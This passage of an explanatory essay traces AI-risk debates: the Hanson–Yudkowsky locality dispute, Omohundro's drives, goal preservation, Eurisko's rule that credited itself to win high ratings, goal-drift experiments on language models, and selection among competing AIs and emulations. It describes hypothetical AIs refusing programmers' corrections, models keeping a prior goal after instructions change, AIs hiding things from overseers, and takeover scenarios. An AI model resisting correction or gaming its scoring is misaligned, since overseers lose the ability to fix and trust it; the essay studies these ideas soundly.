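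Hanson compared this to the "hockey-stick" forecasts in internet companies' business plans, where sales start slowly and then shoot up. A company might study many models of demand and find that they all predict either failure or enormous profits. Investors still shouldn't expect enormous profits, because very few million-dollar investments earn billions. Growth also routinely feeds on itself in ordinary economies. For example, better transport lets regions specialise, and specialists then improve transport. Usually dozens of factors change together, including several such loops, and the result is still ordinary exponential growth.

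Yudkowsky pointed out that Google and Microsoft had grown enormously, which shows that such growth is possible in principle, but Hanson hadn't denied that. Hanson argued that people can easily write down equations that produce explosive growth, and he was right that this is weak evidence about real AIs. But humans still did the inventing in his examples from ordinary economies, and nobody had yet seen what would happen when machines took it over.

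### Could AIs share what they learned?

Yudkowsky made his main argument for locality in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*. He asked readers to imagine two AIs that each see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it. Even if both run the same program, neither can simply copy the other's ideas, because each has stored its ideas in a different form. Sharing ideas is even harder if the AIs have different designs.

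Yudkowsky pointed out that people writing AI programs in 2008 hardly ever bought knowledge that another program had learned. They might get the same raw data, but they had their own program learn from it again, and cheaper computers would make this easier. He allowed that advanced AIs might sell each other general ideas. But an AI that could understand and use such ideas could already do AI research, so he expected the intelligence explosion to have started by then.

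Yudkowsky also doubted that there would be many specialised AIs that could together replace people but could not do so individually. He thought an AI that could do biology research the way humans do would need abilities broad enough to learn many other jobs. In his view, expecting it to do only biology was like expecting an economy to make toasters but no light bulbs.

Hanson replied in *Shared AI Wins* that new technologies usually begin in many incompatible forms and then converge. He argued that academic researchers have little reason to make their programs work together, but companies selling software do. He was also more sympathetic than Yudkowsky to Cyc, a project to give a computer a huge stock of common-sense knowledge. He dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea that raw data and the right architecture alone could produce human-level intelligence. He thought an AI would also need a great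 deal of *content*, meaning facts and anything else that helps it notice useful patterns. He therefore expected that groups that shared content would usually beat loners who started from scratch.

If most AIs used the same content, they would differ less, and customers' choices among them would matter less. Selection would then act more on the content. A useful piece could spread to nearly all the AIs, but so could a harmful one that sold well. Hanson wrote that people who keep to unusual standards tend to end up on the margins. That is a kind of selection among standards, and it can continue even when no AI is far ahead of the others.

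Yudkowsky then considered what would happen if he was wrong and AIs did share their improvements. Biological humans still couldn't install them, and he expected even uploads to struggle, because the human brain is so hard to modify. Humans would be "like a country that no one can invest in". This is close to a selection argument, since those that can use the improvements outgrow those that can't. He concluded that people had to design the first superintelligence carefully instead of letting economics "take its easy, natural course". But he didn't ask which kinds of AI would do best in this shared economy.

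### Which desires would evolve?

Hanson asked this two days later in *Evolved Desires*. He wrote that the future would have either a singleton or several competing powers, and that if powers competed, selection would help determine what creatures want. He thought economists and biologists already had the mathematics to work some of this out.

One result was that selection favors impatience in sexually reproducing species. A parent shares half its genes with each child, so selection makes it value resources given to a child about half as much as its own. Resources saved for a generation can benefit only its children, because by then the parent is too old to reproduce. The parent therefore values resources about half as much for each generation they are delayed. A creature that makes exact copies of itself has no such reason to be impatient. If this is right, copyable minds should come to care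 more about the distant future than humans do, which would help them wherever long-term investment is worthwhile.

Hanson's other results were about risk. If a lineage's resources grow by a factor of r₁ in the first period, r₂ in the second, and so on, then after N periods it has r₁ × r₂ × … × r_N times what it started with. The logarithm of this product is the sum of the logarithms of the factors. So over many independent periods, the lineages that last are those that choose the highest average logarithm of the growth factor in each period.

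Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lineage bets everything on a coin toss in each period. Heads triples its resources and tails cuts them to a fifth. Its resources grow 1.6-fold per toss on average, but a head followed by a tail leaves only 0.6 of the original. After ten heads and ten tails, the lineage has about 0.6 percent of what it started with. A cautious lineage that grows 10 percent in every period has 6.7 times its starting resources over the same 20 periods, which is how this discourages large gambles.

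If the gambling lineage split into thousands of branches, each tossing its own coin, the luck would even out and the lineage would grow about 1.6-fold per period. Hanson therefore expected evolved creatures to be indifferent to contests within their own lineage but terrified of disasters that could hit the whole lineage. That would give them a reason to avoid an all-out war for the solar system.

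Shulman had argued that they would accept such wars. Reachable resources are finite, so a lineage that wanted as much of them as possible should value a 1 percent chance of getting everything as highly as a safe 1 percent share. In the coin-toss example, average wealth grows about 12,000-fold over twenty tosses because a few lucky lineages become enormous, so a creature that cares only about the average would keep betting. Shulman added that creatures with foresight could choose whatever worked best in each situation, so selection wouldn't remove those that wanted the largest total.

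Hanson replied that selection couldn't have prepared creatures for a final gamble, because none of their ancestors had faced one. He added that the creatures would have to be quite sure a war was the last before betting everything on it. Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's mathematics for repeated gambles that multiply a lineage's resources. But he pointed out that a creature that wanted as many descendants as possible would make the same cautious choices. Selection acts only on behaviour, so it wouldn't favour creatures that valued the logarithm for its own sake.

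Yudkowsky's point limits what we can predict from Hanson's result. Two kinds of creature might behave identically for a billion years and then differ when one believes it has reached the last gamble. Hanson's result also assumes many rounds of competition. If one AI takes over within weeks, there is no time for selection to make it cautious, and its attitude to risk will depend mostly on how its makers built and trained it.

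### How each of them summed up

On 7 December, Hanson wrote that "the real sticking point seems to be locality". He contrasted content, which comes in small pieces that can be moved from one system to another, with architecture, the most important and least modular part of a system. If AIs improved mostly by adding shared content, he found it hard to see how one project could get far ahead. A single winner would need a rapid series of powerful insights about architecture. Even twenty insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness would make it only about a million times more effective, which Hanson thought was nowhere near enough. He saw little sign of such insights in AI research, where people kept reusing a few old ideas.

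Yudkowsky replied that it was much easier to argue that AIs wouldn't leave each other behind than that they wouldn't leave humans behind. If AIs didn't care about people, he argued, they could all gain by agreeing to cut humans out. Hanson answered that AIs would depend on property rights and other institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and wouldn't want to endanger these by exterminating humans. He also thought developers should show that they could pay for any harm their AIs did, perhaps through insurance, as pit bull owners should.

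Hanson's answer gives AIs a reason to be careful, but past societies have protected property among their own members while taking land from outsiders. AIs might find it just as easy to keep their institutions while excluding humans. Even if AIs respected human property, humans could be outcompeted in Bostrom's second sense, keeping what they had while their share of the total shrank.

Yudkowsky gave his own account of the disagreement the next day, in *True Sources of Disagreement*. He thought Hanson treated future minds as black boxes that were cheaper and more numerous than humans but otherwise much like them. Yudkowsky wanted to ask what would happen if someone changed the mind inside the box, making it larger, faster or better designed. A 2-gigahertz processor can perform about 10^15 sequential operations in a week, which sounds like a short time to a human.

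Yudkowsky admitted to a bias of his own, writing that "I don't spend much time thinking about more than one box at a time". When he imagined extra hardware, he thought about building a bigger mind with it, whereas Hanson thought about having more minds. Selection requires more than one agent, so this habit made it easy for Yudkowsky to leave selection out without arguing against it.

### Locality since 2008

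Language models have since weakened Yudkowsky's argument about sharing. Companies often publish a model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training, and other developers use them as a starting point. A model can also learn from another model's written answers, even if the two represent information in completely different forms. In January 2025, only four months after OpenAI announced o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek also used R1's answers to train smaller models that other companies had built.

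AI designs have also converged, as Hanson predicted. Most leading language models are based on the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. But Hanson was too pessimistic about raw data, because these models learn mainly from huge amounts of text, not from common sense entered by hand. He was closer when he told Yudkowsky in a comment that an AI would have to inherit large parts of what humans already know, since human writing contains much of that knowledge. Yudkowsky was right that developers would often repeat the learning themselves, and the leading companies still train their largest models from scratch.

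In late 2026, several companies are still competing to build the most capable AI. This is good evidence that important ideas can spread between projects, but people have done much of the research and copying so far. Yudkowsky expected one AI to get far ahead of the others after AIs could do AI research themselves, so close competition before then doesn't refute him.

His question about Intel is also worth asking of companies that use AI in their own research. Suppose writing code takes half a research team's time and an AI learns to do it instantly. The team then works twice as fast, but an even better coding AI won't speed it up any further. A company could therefore truthfully report that AI writes nearly all its code and still have only a weak feedback loop. The loop becomes strong if each new model also speeds up the rest of the research, including choosing experiments and understanding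 the results.

Even a short lag could become decisive at the growth rates Hanson predicted. A project four months behind would have a sixteenth of the leader's capacity if AI projects doubled their capacity every month, and less than a hundred-thousandth if they doubled it every week. Followers would stay close only if AI sped up copying about as much as it sped up discovery.

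## Why were an AI's goals expected to stay fixed?

Even a project with a decisive lead would gain little from choosing its AI's goals well if those goals soon changed. An AI that rewrites itself thousands of times could change them each time. Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro nevertheless expected a capable AI's goals to last, because the AI would try to protect them.

### Judging a change by present goals

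Suppose an AI's goal gives every possible future a score, U. Economists call this kind of score a utility function. The AI considers replacing its goal with a different one, V. It predicts what it would do in each case and compares the results, but it makes the comparison with the goal it has now. It will therefore keep U whenever

E[U | keep U] > E[U | adopt V]

E means the average the AI expects, given its uncertainty. V's own score doesn't appear on either side.

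For example, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to save lives expects to save 1,000 next year. If it switched to the goal of planting trees, it would plant five million trees and save 20 lives by accident. It refuses to switch because it compares the two outcomes using its current goal, which gives no value to trees.

Yudkowsky's usual illustration was a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi doesn't want anyone to die, and he knows that he would kill if he took the pill, so he refuses it. His concern for the victims is enough reason to refuse, even if he has no attachment to his own character.

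The inequality usually holds, because an agent trying to produce something tends to produce more of it than an agent that isn't. But a side payment can reverse it. Suppose a donor offers the life-saving AI enough money to save 1,500 people if it agrees to be turned into a tree-planter. By its present goal, saving 1,520 lives is better than saving 1,000, so it should accept.

### Omohundro's drives

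In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) listed several "drives" that he expected in advanced AIs of any design, including goal preservation, self-protection and acquiring resources. By a drive he meant a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. He was arguing against the idea that an AI with a harmless goal would be harmless.

Omohundro's main example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute presentation of the paper, was a robot that only wants to play chess. If the robot finds a faster algorithm, it will play better for the rest of its existence, but if it makes a mistake that slightly alters its goal, it will do worse by its present standards for just as long. Omohundro therefore expected the robot to study itself carefully before changing anything. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later page on his website,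 adds that the robot would even resist learning to like checkers, because it would then play less chess.

Omohundro accepted some exceptions. An AI might have a peculiar goal about the contents of its own memory, or it might delete parts of its goal to save storage if it never expected to need them. He thought neither was likely. Carl Shulman had suggested another case, in which an AI gives itself a desire for revenge and shows this to its rivals to deter attacks. Self-Aware Systems adds that a very poor AI might let a marketer pay it to promote products, and that an AI facing defeat in war might accept new goals that kept part of its old ones rather than be destroyed.

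Revenge, payment and surrender can give an AI reasons to change its goals, but all three require other agents. An AI that rules the world has nobody to deter and no conqueror to bargain with, so it has fewer reasons to change its goals than an AI with competitors. People who already expected a single AI to win therefore had better grounds for expecting its goals to last than people who expected many AIs to compete.

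### Stability as something to build

Yudkowsky had made much the same argument seven years earlier, in *Creating Friendly AI*. People asked him why an AI that could modify itself wouldn't modify its goals. He answered, "Because a Friendly AI wouldn't want to modify the goal system." But he didn't assume that every AI would want to keep its goals, and much of the work is about how to build one that would.

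He knew of a program that had damaged its own goals. Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, invented rules of thumb and rated how useful they were. One rule earned almost the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the discoverers of any valuable idea. Another rule was that all the rules Eurisko had invented were terrible and should be deleted, and Eurisko deleted that rule as one of the first. Lenat responded to the cheating by preventing the rest of the program from changing a small part of the code.

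Yudkowsky thought this would work for a young AI but not for one able to rewrite any part of itself. He blamed Eurisko's trouble on its lack of foresight and thought a cleverer program would have predicted the damage and avoided it. He wanted an AI to leave its goals alone until it could make such predictions. He expected it to learn to do so at about the time it needed to make changes. If the ability to make changes came first, the AI could ruin its goals before it understood why it should keep them.

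He wanted every feature of a mature AI to have a reason that the AI itself accepted. If someone deletes a fast method of sorting lists, an AI that wants to be efficient will notice the gap and reinvent it. The AI will also sooner or later remove any command that programmers insert but its goals don't support. For this reason, he objected to controlling an AI with built-in prohibitions like Asimov's laws.

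He applied this to safeguards under the heading "Unity of Will". A young Friendly AI that had to assess another new, untested AI would recommend precautions. If it had no bias in its own favour, it should recommend the same precautions for itself. It might even help build safeguards that its own future versions couldn't defeat, such as a permanent record of its thoughts to stop those versions from hiding anything from the programmers.

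An AI judging by its present goals would have good reason to distrust a future version of itself that wanted to hide something, and this distrust would help it keep those goals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one future version in a hundred goes wrong and always wants to hide the fact, while one sound version in a thousand has a good reason to hide something. Among 100,000 versions, 1,000 faulty ones and 99 sound ones would want to hide something, so about 91 percent of the versions that wanted to hide something would be faulty.

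The same stability protects bad goals. Yudkowsky imagined a programmer who tells an AI to love its mother and father, meaning its makers. The AI decides to turn the universe into copies of them. When the programmer objects and tries to revise the goal, the AI refuses, because the revision would lead to fewer copies.

So he wanted an AI to treat the goals its programmers had written as evidence of what they had meant, and to correct their mistakes. The AI's aim of getting Friendliness right would stay fixed while its account of what Friendliness required improved. This is a better design than one that makes a programmer's first attempt permanent, but it is harder to check, because an observer may not be able to tell whether a change to the AI's goals corrects an error or introduces one.

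### Breeding and self-redesign

In the section "Directed Evolution in Goal Systems", Yudkowsky compared two ways to improve an AI. When an AI redesigns itself, a feature survives if the AI knows about it and wants to keep it. When programmers breed AIs, a feature survives only if it improves results on the programmers' tests. If the test is chess, breeding will eventually strip out anything that doesn't help at chess, including any concern for people. The argument that an AI will preserve its goals therefore applies to self-redesign but not to blind breeding.

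Yudkowsky also doubted that an intelligent AI would choose to breed. Suppose it has 1,000 units of computing power for improving itself, and testing a change takes 10. It can use 990 units to think of the best change it can and test that, use 90 units to think of each of ten changes and test them all, or test a hundred random changes without any thought. He expected concentrated thought to do better as the AI matured, except perhaps for very small pieces of code.

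In case he was wrong, he described how a Friendly AI might breed copies of itself safely. Every mutation would go through two inspections. The AI would design the first to catch every dangerous change without the second, using a tenth of the available computing power. The second would use all the available power. If the second ever caught something the first had missed, everyone should abandon the project. He reasoned that about a thousand faults would get past the first for every one that got past both, so the warning would come early.

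This rule is sensible if faults range smoothly from obvious to subtle. It is less reliable if some faults are invisible to both inspections, which could easily happen when the same AI designs both inspections.

### Goals that nobody wrote down

The inequality assumes that the AI has a definite U to judge changes by. Omohundro knew that early AIs might not have one, because their makers might leave the goals implicit in a complicated algorithm. He expected an AI to work out what its goals were and state them clearly, so that later versions could preserve them.

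He also expected it to remove contradictions in its preferences. His example was someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person could travel in circles forever, wasting time and fuel. An AI that noticed such a circle in its own preferences would want to break it.

But it could do this in three ways. Reversing its preference for Chicago over Memphis would make Memphis its favourite city. Reversing its preference for Memphis over New York would make New York its favourite, and reversing its preference for New York over Chicago would make Chicago its favourite. Its present preferences can't settle the choice, because they conflict. An AI with conflicting goals may therefore end up with clear and stable ones that depend partly on which preferences it happened to reverse.

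A goal can also become unclear when an AI learns more about the world. Suppose programmers tell an AI to keep as many people alive as possible, and its model of the world contains only biological people. Later, it learns that uploads (human minds running on computers) are possible. If uploads count as people, it might fill every computer with them, and if they don't, it might delete them all to make room for hospitals. The original goal doesn't cover this case, even though the AI never decided to change the goal.

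Peter de Blanc called this an *ontological crisis* in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An ontology is the set of things and states in an agent's model of the world. For very simple models, he proposed matching the states of the new model to those of the old one so that the agent's actions had effects as similar as possible in both, then transferring the old scores to the new states. The method is reasonable when the new model is a more detailed version of the old one, but it doesn't settle whether an upload is a person, since an upload resembles a person in some ways but not others.

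### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, found a difficulty that remains even if an AI's goal is explicit and its concepts never change. They considered an AI that acts only when it can prove that the action serves its goal. Call the axioms and rules it uses in its proofs T. The AI wants to build a faster successor that has the same goal and also relies on T. To approve the successor, it would like to reason as follows:

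1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action serves the goal.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore every action the successor takes will serve the goal.

The AI can verify the first step from the successor's design. The second step is the problem, because the AI has to prove it using T itself. In 1955, the logician Martin Löb showed that if T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" for some statement S, then T can already prove S. If T could prove that all its own theorems were true, it could prove "if T proves that 2 + 2 = 5, then 2 + 2 = 5", and by Löb's theorem it could then prove that 2 + 2 = 5. So if T is free of contradictions, it can't prove that everything it proves is true.

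The AI could approve a successor that relied on a weaker system, T₁, if T was strong enough to prove T₁ reliable. That successor could then approve one that used a still weaker system, T₂. But each generation would be able to prove less than the one before, so an AI meant to improve itself would become less able to justify its actions, until it could not approve another successor.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described partial ways around the obstacle. The obstacle also matters less for an AI that acts on probabilities, since people trust their own future judgement without proving anything about it. Still, in 2013 nobody had a satisfactory mathematical account of how even this highly simplified agent could trust a successor just like itself, though that doesn't show that an AI's goals would change. By then, how to keep an AI's goals stable was an open research problem at the organisation most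 closely associated with the single-AI picture.

### Tests on language models

Researchers can now test, in a limited sense, whether an AI system keeps a goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage the investments of an imaginary firm. The opening instructions gave the model a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The model then received messages that pushed it towards profit, including news of more successful rivals and emails from unhappy investors, but none directly told it to change its goal.

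Arike and colleagues measured drift by comparing each run with one without pressure. If a model put 80 percent of its available money into suitable shares without pressure and 60 percent with it, its drift score was 0.2. They ran every version of the test 20 times on each of four models. When the instructions stated the goal simply, scores after 30 rounds ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. Telling the model that the assigned goal was its "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case.

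In a harder test of whether an AI might come to treat a means as an end, the model was told to seek profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right shares after the switch in all 240 runs, even after 64 rounds of seeking profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds. The models were generally worse at selling their old, polluting shares than at choosing new ones.

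Arike and colleagues then tested whether the models drifted simply because they lost track of distant instructions, in which case any long text in between should cause drift. Most models drifted much less when the researchers replaced the profit-seeking rounds with a single token (a short piece of text) repeated to the same total length. When the researchers instead replaced the model's earlier answers with random nonsense, drift rose with the number of nonsense answers. These results suggest that the models were continuing the pattern of their own past behaviour, although most of the supporting correlations weren't statistically significant.

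In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models and found almost no drift under pressure alone. They then gave each model the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and asked the model to continue it for ten more rounds. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted too, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the original goal. In a version with 32 rounds of a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered. Most models did better in a simulated emergency room, where the goal was to put insured patients first, so the effect depends on the task.

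In another test, Menon and colleagues had a model seek profit for 15 rounds, then rewrote its opening instructions to make cutting emissions its goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit. This looks like the goal preservation that Omohundro predicted, but a tendency to continue established patterns could explain it equally well. The same tendency can also make a model lose its current goal.

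The argument about Gandhi is about agents that foresee a change in their goals and decide whether to accept it. The models in these tests apparently drifted without making any such decision, so the tests don't refute the argument. The tests also used only goals given in instructions, and values learned in training may be more stable. But the results show that a system can plan quite well and still lose its goal in a way the argument doesn't cover. They also show that one system can pass its drift to another through a shared record, which is a simple form of inheritance.

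### When every agent keeps its goals

The mix of goals in a population of AIs can change even if every AI keeps its own goal. Suppose there are 900 AIs with goal A and 100 with goal B. None of them ever changes its goal, and all their copies are exact. Those with goal A increase by 10 percent a year. Those with goal B put more of their resources into copying themselves and increase by 20 percent. After 26 years, B is the more common goal, and after 50 years about nine AIs in ten have it.

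Price's equation separates these two kinds of value drift. If each AI scores 1 for having goal B and 0 for having goal A, the average score is the share of AIs with goal B. Goal preservation makes the transmission term zero, but it doesn't affect the covariance term, because AIs with goal B still leave more successors. In the example, this difference alone raises B's share from 10 percent to about 10.8 percent in the first year.

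Omohundro's other drives might make the covariance smaller. If nearly every goal gives an AI a reason to acquire resources, AIs with very different goals may grow at similar rates, and selection would then have little effect on which goals last. This is most plausible for goals an AI can postpone, such as filling distant galaxies with art. Looking after people alive now would take resources away from growth early on, so selection could still favour goals that leave them out.

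If there is only one AI, the covariance is zero whatever its goal is, because no other AI could leave more successors. Only the transmission term remains, so values can drift only if the AI changes its goals as it rewrites itself. Gandhi's pill, Eurisko's cheating rule and the Löbian obstacle all concern how to prevent this. Solving these problems completely would make a single AI's values permanent, but it would not change the covariance in a world of many AIs.

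Yudkowsky did consider a population in *Creating Friendly AI*, where he expected a community of Friendly AIs to inspect new members for faults. Omohundro argued in his talk that markets and natural selection both push agents to become more rational, because rivals exploit irrational behaviour. He also argued that an AI examining its own design would go further and remove weaknesses that no rival had yet found. In this argument, competition makes each agent better at pursuing the goal it already has, but Omohundro doesn't discuss in the talk whether competition would also make some goals more common than others.

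## What did writers stop analysing, and what survived?

By 2010, the Singularity Institute's main approach to AI risk was to promote AI whose good goals would stay the same as it improved itself. That approach suits a world with one dominant AI. The research agenda the institute published in 2014, after it had become MIRI, offers little help to anyone asking which kinds of AI would spread, as we would expect if this approach had displaced selection arguments. But people close to the institute continued to write about selection in papers, essays and books.

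### Three texts compared

*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) introduced the institute's concerns in nine short sections. *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out MIRI's technical research programme in about 12 pages. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) has 320 pages in the edition that includes his afterword.

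The table sorts their contents into three groups, which can overlap. "Selection" covers any claim that some kinds of AI or emulation will spread at the expense of others. The figures for the book are rough because they come from the page numbers of its chapters and sections.

| Text | One AI's goals and design | Several AIs or developers | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2010 introduction | The main approach | Brief mentions of treaties and an arms race | Brief mentions in three of nine sections |
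| The 2014 agenda | All six research topics | Part of one topic, and a few sentences on careless teams | None as a danger |
| *Superintelligence* | About 121 pages on an AI's motives and how to control them | A 32-page chapter, and 11 pages on races and collaboration | About 13 pages of that chapter |

The space a text gives a topic is a poor measure of how important its writers think the topic is. Soares and Fallenstein left out program verification, which they called "absolutely crucial", because plenty of people were already working on it. The three texts had different purposes and came from a small group of people who knew each other. The table also doesn't show how much space comparable writers gave to selection in the 1990s, so it can't show a decline since then.

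The institute's two texts differ. In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that AIs developed under evolutionary pressure would put resources into reproduction instead of supporting humans. They wanted evolutionary theorists to look for ways to prevent dangerous dynamics among emulations, and they recommended Bostrom's 2004 paper. They admitted that the institute was too small to do all this research itself and hoped to interest others in it.

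They also compared the first self-improving AIs to the first RNA molecule that could copy itself. Although crude, the molecule mattered because it came first, they wrote, and those AIs might shape later civilisations in the same way. But selection has changed the molecule's descendants beyond recognition. An early AI's values could last that long only if something prevented similar changes.

In the 2014 agenda, evolution appears only as an illustration. Researchers had used simulated evolution to try to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, but the process turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Soares and Fallenstein took this as a warning that a powerful search can find solutions its designers never imagined. They listed 15 open problems, including how an AI could trust a smarter successor and how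 to make an AI accept correction, but none about which AIs would become common.

### Questions that got little attention

Neither of the institute's texts examined which AI designs would win customers. For example, an assistant that often stops to check with people might lose to a cheaper one that acts alone. Predicting whether it would lose requires facts about prices, accidents and liability that a theory of how to give an AI good goals doesn't supply.

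The agenda does mention pressure on developers. Soares and Fallenstein thought people might learn enough to set off an intelligence explosion before they knew how to make the result safe, and that teams might then cut corners. They gave this as a reason to study safe design early, but didn't ask what would make a team more or less careful.

Bargaining between AIs got somewhat more attention. The agenda cites work from 2014 on programs that read each other's code before playing a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. One such program cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of this program cooperate because of Löb's theorem, which also made it hard for an AI to trust its successor. The result covers two players in one game and doesn't show whether such programs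 would spread among rivals that hide their code.

The agenda also left out the slow loss of human influence. Soares and Fallenstein expected conflict because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and a superintelligence would want the resources humans are using. But humans could also be outcompeted in Bostrom's second sense, in which they keep their property but their share of wealth, and perhaps their political influence, shrinks every year.

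### Shulman's superorganisms

The most detailed selection argument from inside the institute concerned emulations. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, asked what would happen if some emulations didn't mind being deleted. He used *superorganism* to mean a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims, as worker bees do for a hive.

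Such a group can get more work out of each computer. People work much better when they are rested and interested than when they are tired or bored. A superorganism can save an emulation at its best moment, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy when the task is done. An emulation that wanted to go on living would object to being deleted. Shulman thought using fresh copies this way might multiply output severalfold for jobs that take less than an hour.

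Suppose, with invented numbers, that an hour of computing costs $1. An ordinary emulation does one task in that time, and a fresh copy in the superorganism does three. While ordinary emulations do most of the work, competition keeps the price of a task near $1, so the superorganism earns $3 for every dollar it spends. It buys more computers and takes more of the work, until the price falls towards 33 cents. Ordinary emulations can then no longer pay for the computers they run on.

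A superorganism could also improve its workers faster. It could test different teaching methods on thousands of copies, copy the best students to make the next generation, and delete the rest. It could experiment on the emulation software in the same way. Most changes to the software would probably damage the mind, but the superorganism would need only an occasional success.

The third advantage is trust, because copies of one saved emulation start with the same loyalties, which the group can test as thoroughly as it likes. Different experiences might later make the copies' values diverge, but they agree to be deleted before this happens. In terms of Price's equation, frequent deletion keeps the transmission term near zero within each lineage, so selection acts mainly on the differences between lineages.

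Shulman thought ordinary human minds could accept deletion. In a survey he cited, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. People with that view might not mind being deleted, and others might accept it for a cause, as soldiers accept the risk of death. Investors would need only a few such people, since each could be copied into millions of workers. This is sorting, as in Hanson's 1994 model, but it favours devotion to a group instead of willingness to work for low pay.

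A government could ban the practice, but a country without the ban might soon be much richer, and it might also be more willing to fight. Shulman imagined a first strike that would destroy the enemy but leave the attacker with only 10 percent of its own population. Ordinary individuals would each face a 90 percent chance of death, but a superorganism could treat the loss as a temporary shortage of hardware. If its numbers doubled every two weeks, it would recover in less than seven weeks.

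Shulman concluded that superorganisms would tend to take over unless a singleton controlled evolution. Superorganisms would also make a singleton easier to build, because copies of one trusted mind could staff an entire police force or bureaucracy. Two rival superorganisms could enforce a treaty with inspection teams that included copies from both sides, resetting the inspectors regularly to stop them from carrying secrets home. These methods could prevent ruinous competition or support a permanent dictatorship, and Shulman took both possibilities seriously.

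The economic part of the argument is strong if emulations arrive before cheaper kinds of AI and most work divides into short tasks. The military part is weaker because an army of identical minds shares every blind spot. An enemy that learns to deceive or corrupt one soldier can do the same to all of them. A superorganism would need some variety to protect itself, but that would bring back part of the disagreement the superorganism was supposed to avoid.

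### The multipolar chapter of *Superintelligence*

The chapter on multipolar outcomes in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is the third longest of fifteen. *Superintelligence 17*, notes from Grace's reading group, still refers to the "small space" it takes up, and cautions that this probably doesn't reflect a broader consensus that a singleton is more likely or more important.

According to the same notes, Bostrom began with a collapse in wages like the one Hanson had described for uploads. Owners of capital become very rich, and everyone else depends on charity or redistribution. But if every new person or AI receives a share of a common pool, the types that reproduce most become more common until the shares are tiny. Requiring parents to provide for their offspring, as Yudkowsky had suggested for the Sysop, would avoid this.

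In the middle of the chapter, Bostrom returns to the fears in his 2004 paper. According to *Superintelligence 18*, the notes for the following week, he also considers emulations that live only long enough to finish a task. In roughly the last ten pages, he asks whether a multipolar world would later become a singleton, with superorganisms and treaties as two possible routes.

Readers of these notes supplied some of the missing analysis of law and property. One proposed that the law treat a person and all their copies as a single citizen, with a fixed number of votes and a fixed income. Copying yourself would then give you no extra power, and you would have to support your copies yourself. Another reader asked when a copy that had changed a great deal should be free to leave. A third pointed out that lineages devoted to competition might take property from the others by force, hacking, persuasion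 or politics. Preventing this would require a monopoly on power, which the reader thought led back to a singleton. Ordinary states already have such a monopoly at home, though, so the scheme might work inside one country. It would still face the difficulty Bostrom had raised earlier, of rival countries with harsher rules.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analysed pressure on developers mathematically. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level, c, between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

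Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader's skill is higher by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can win only by choosing slightly less than s − d, and winning is then worth about s − d to it. Losing is worth (1 − e) × s. It therefore prefers to lose as long as

s ≤ d / e

The leader can safely choose the smaller of d / e and 1, so it can be careful when its lead is big but has to take risks when enmity is strong.

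If the maximum skill is 1 and enmity is total (e = 1), the leader's average lead over one rival is a third, so the chance of disaster is about 67 percent. With four rivals, the average lead is a sixth and the chance is 83 percent. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the chance of disaster from 67 to 42 percent. Surprisingly, the chance also falls from 67 to 50 percent if neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own. Both teams then choose s = 0.5, because neither knows it is in a close race.

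The model shows how competition can make everyone less safe even if nobody wants a disaster. But it ends when the first AI appears, and nothing in it reproduces. It therefore keeps the single-AI picture. It covers competition among developers, but it can't show which AIs would spread if several teams succeeded.

### Moloch and *The Age of Em*

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, linked competition between people to competition between future minds in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so none of them earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month. If all the farms use filters, each earns $700. If one owner stops filtering, he earns $999 and the others drop to $699. The others then have the same reason to stop,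 and the lake ends up polluted again.

Alexander saw the same pattern in arms races, politics and the futures Hanson and Bostrom described. In each, those who give up something valuable for an advantage do better than those who don't. The lake example by itself shows only bad incentives, since the owners can change their minds without anyone going out of business. Selection begins when careless farms buy out careful ones. Alexander thought that spare resources, physical limits and coordination had so far kept such competition from destroying everything people value, and that technology would remove some of these restraints. His remedy was a superintelligence with human values, powerful enough to overrule every competitor.

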